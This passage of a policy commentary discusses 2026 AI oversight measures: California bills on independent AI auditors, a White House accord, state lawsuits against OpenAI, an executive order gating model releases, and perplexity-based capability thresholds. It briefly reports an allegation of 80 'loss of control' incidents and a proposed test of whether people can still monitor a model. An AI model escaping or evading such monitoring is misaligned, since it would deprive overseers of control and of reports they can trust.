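California's legislature passed two bills in 2026 on independent AI assessors and auditors, which OpenAI summarises in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would create rules on the registration, independence, transparency and accountability of AI auditors. On this account, neither bill specifies what a developer's safety statement must contain, so a generalised assertion would not violate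 either. The bills would help readers judge whether the outsider who endorsed the statement was competent and free of conflicts of interest.

OpenAI endorsed both bills on 9 September, when they were on their way to the governor. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, acknowledged that the company had not previously supported some of the bills it now endorsed, and said that a recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind. OpenAI would still prefer Congress to require independent assessments, so that the same standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access apply nationwide. A single standard would also make it harder for developers to choose a lenient auditor in another state. But a weak federal standard that overrode state laws could leave every state with weak rules.

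The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies and President Trump signed on 29 September, has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory that published a general assertion would face no penalty, but one that falsely claimed in public to be keeping the Accord's promises might break a state law against misleading statements.

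### The suits against OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges, but has not yet proved, that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

The allegations that ITPro quotes are about OpenAI's conduct and do not identify a particular safety statement as false. But if there were 80 incidents, a court could compare what OpenAI's staff knew after each one with what the company was telling the public about its safeguards at the time. Specific claims about monitoring or containment would be the easiest to test this way. General expressions of confidence would be harder to test, unless internal documents showed that the people responsible did not share that confidence.

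Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already asked a court in September for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approved its safeguards. Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the case has merit. The passages he quotes from the motion show that developers' candor can be used against them in court, because Uthmeier relies on OpenAI's admissions that it does not fully know how its product works and that the technology could threaten human survival.

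Lawyers who read such a motion may advise a company to leave its doubts out of the next safety case, making that safety case less useful to the people deciding. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith limits penalties under SB 53 but does not stop another state from quoting an honest admission. Legislators could treat disclosing a doubt as evidence of care and still hold the company responsible for going ahead despite it.

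### Approval without a published standard

A government can also control releases without telling developers what they have to show. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up an officially voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House official, argues that the order made approval compulsory in practice. The administration then revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model because of security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

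According to the commentary, nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval, including the officials who gave it. The author expected the government to refuse every general release until it had a standard, and feared the standard might be secret because the testing programme was classified. He also doubted the government could write a good standard soon. The new head of the government's AI testing centre had lost his job within days, and the centre's staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the period.

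The author notes that his views are not OpenAI's, and he accepts that the danger was real and that the government had to act. His worry about lasting refusal proved too pessimistic, since OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September. But the problem he describes exists regardless of how often officials refuse approval. A developer that doesn't know the standard cannot tell which evidence to collect, and its experts can state only that the model seems safe to them. Officials who approve the model on that basis are also making a generalised assertion. If officials refuse, the developer doesn't know what to fix.

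There is a case for acting before a standard exists. Officials who had just learned of a dangerous ability could not responsibly wait months for an agreed test, and a rule written in haste might have been obsolete by the autumn. The commentary argues that developers can learn which safeguards work only by releasing models to many users. That is a good reason to release models cautiously and in stages, but a weak reason to release one whose first serious misuse could be a disaster. A temporary restriction is easier to defend if the government publishes its reasons and sets a date to review them.

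Developers have since proposed standards themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders to require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. For the first level, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

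It would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator that used them would rely on a developer's attestation of fact to decide when that developer owes it a safety case. Before perplexity could serve as a legal threshold, someone outside the companies would have to choose the text, keep it secret and run the measurement.
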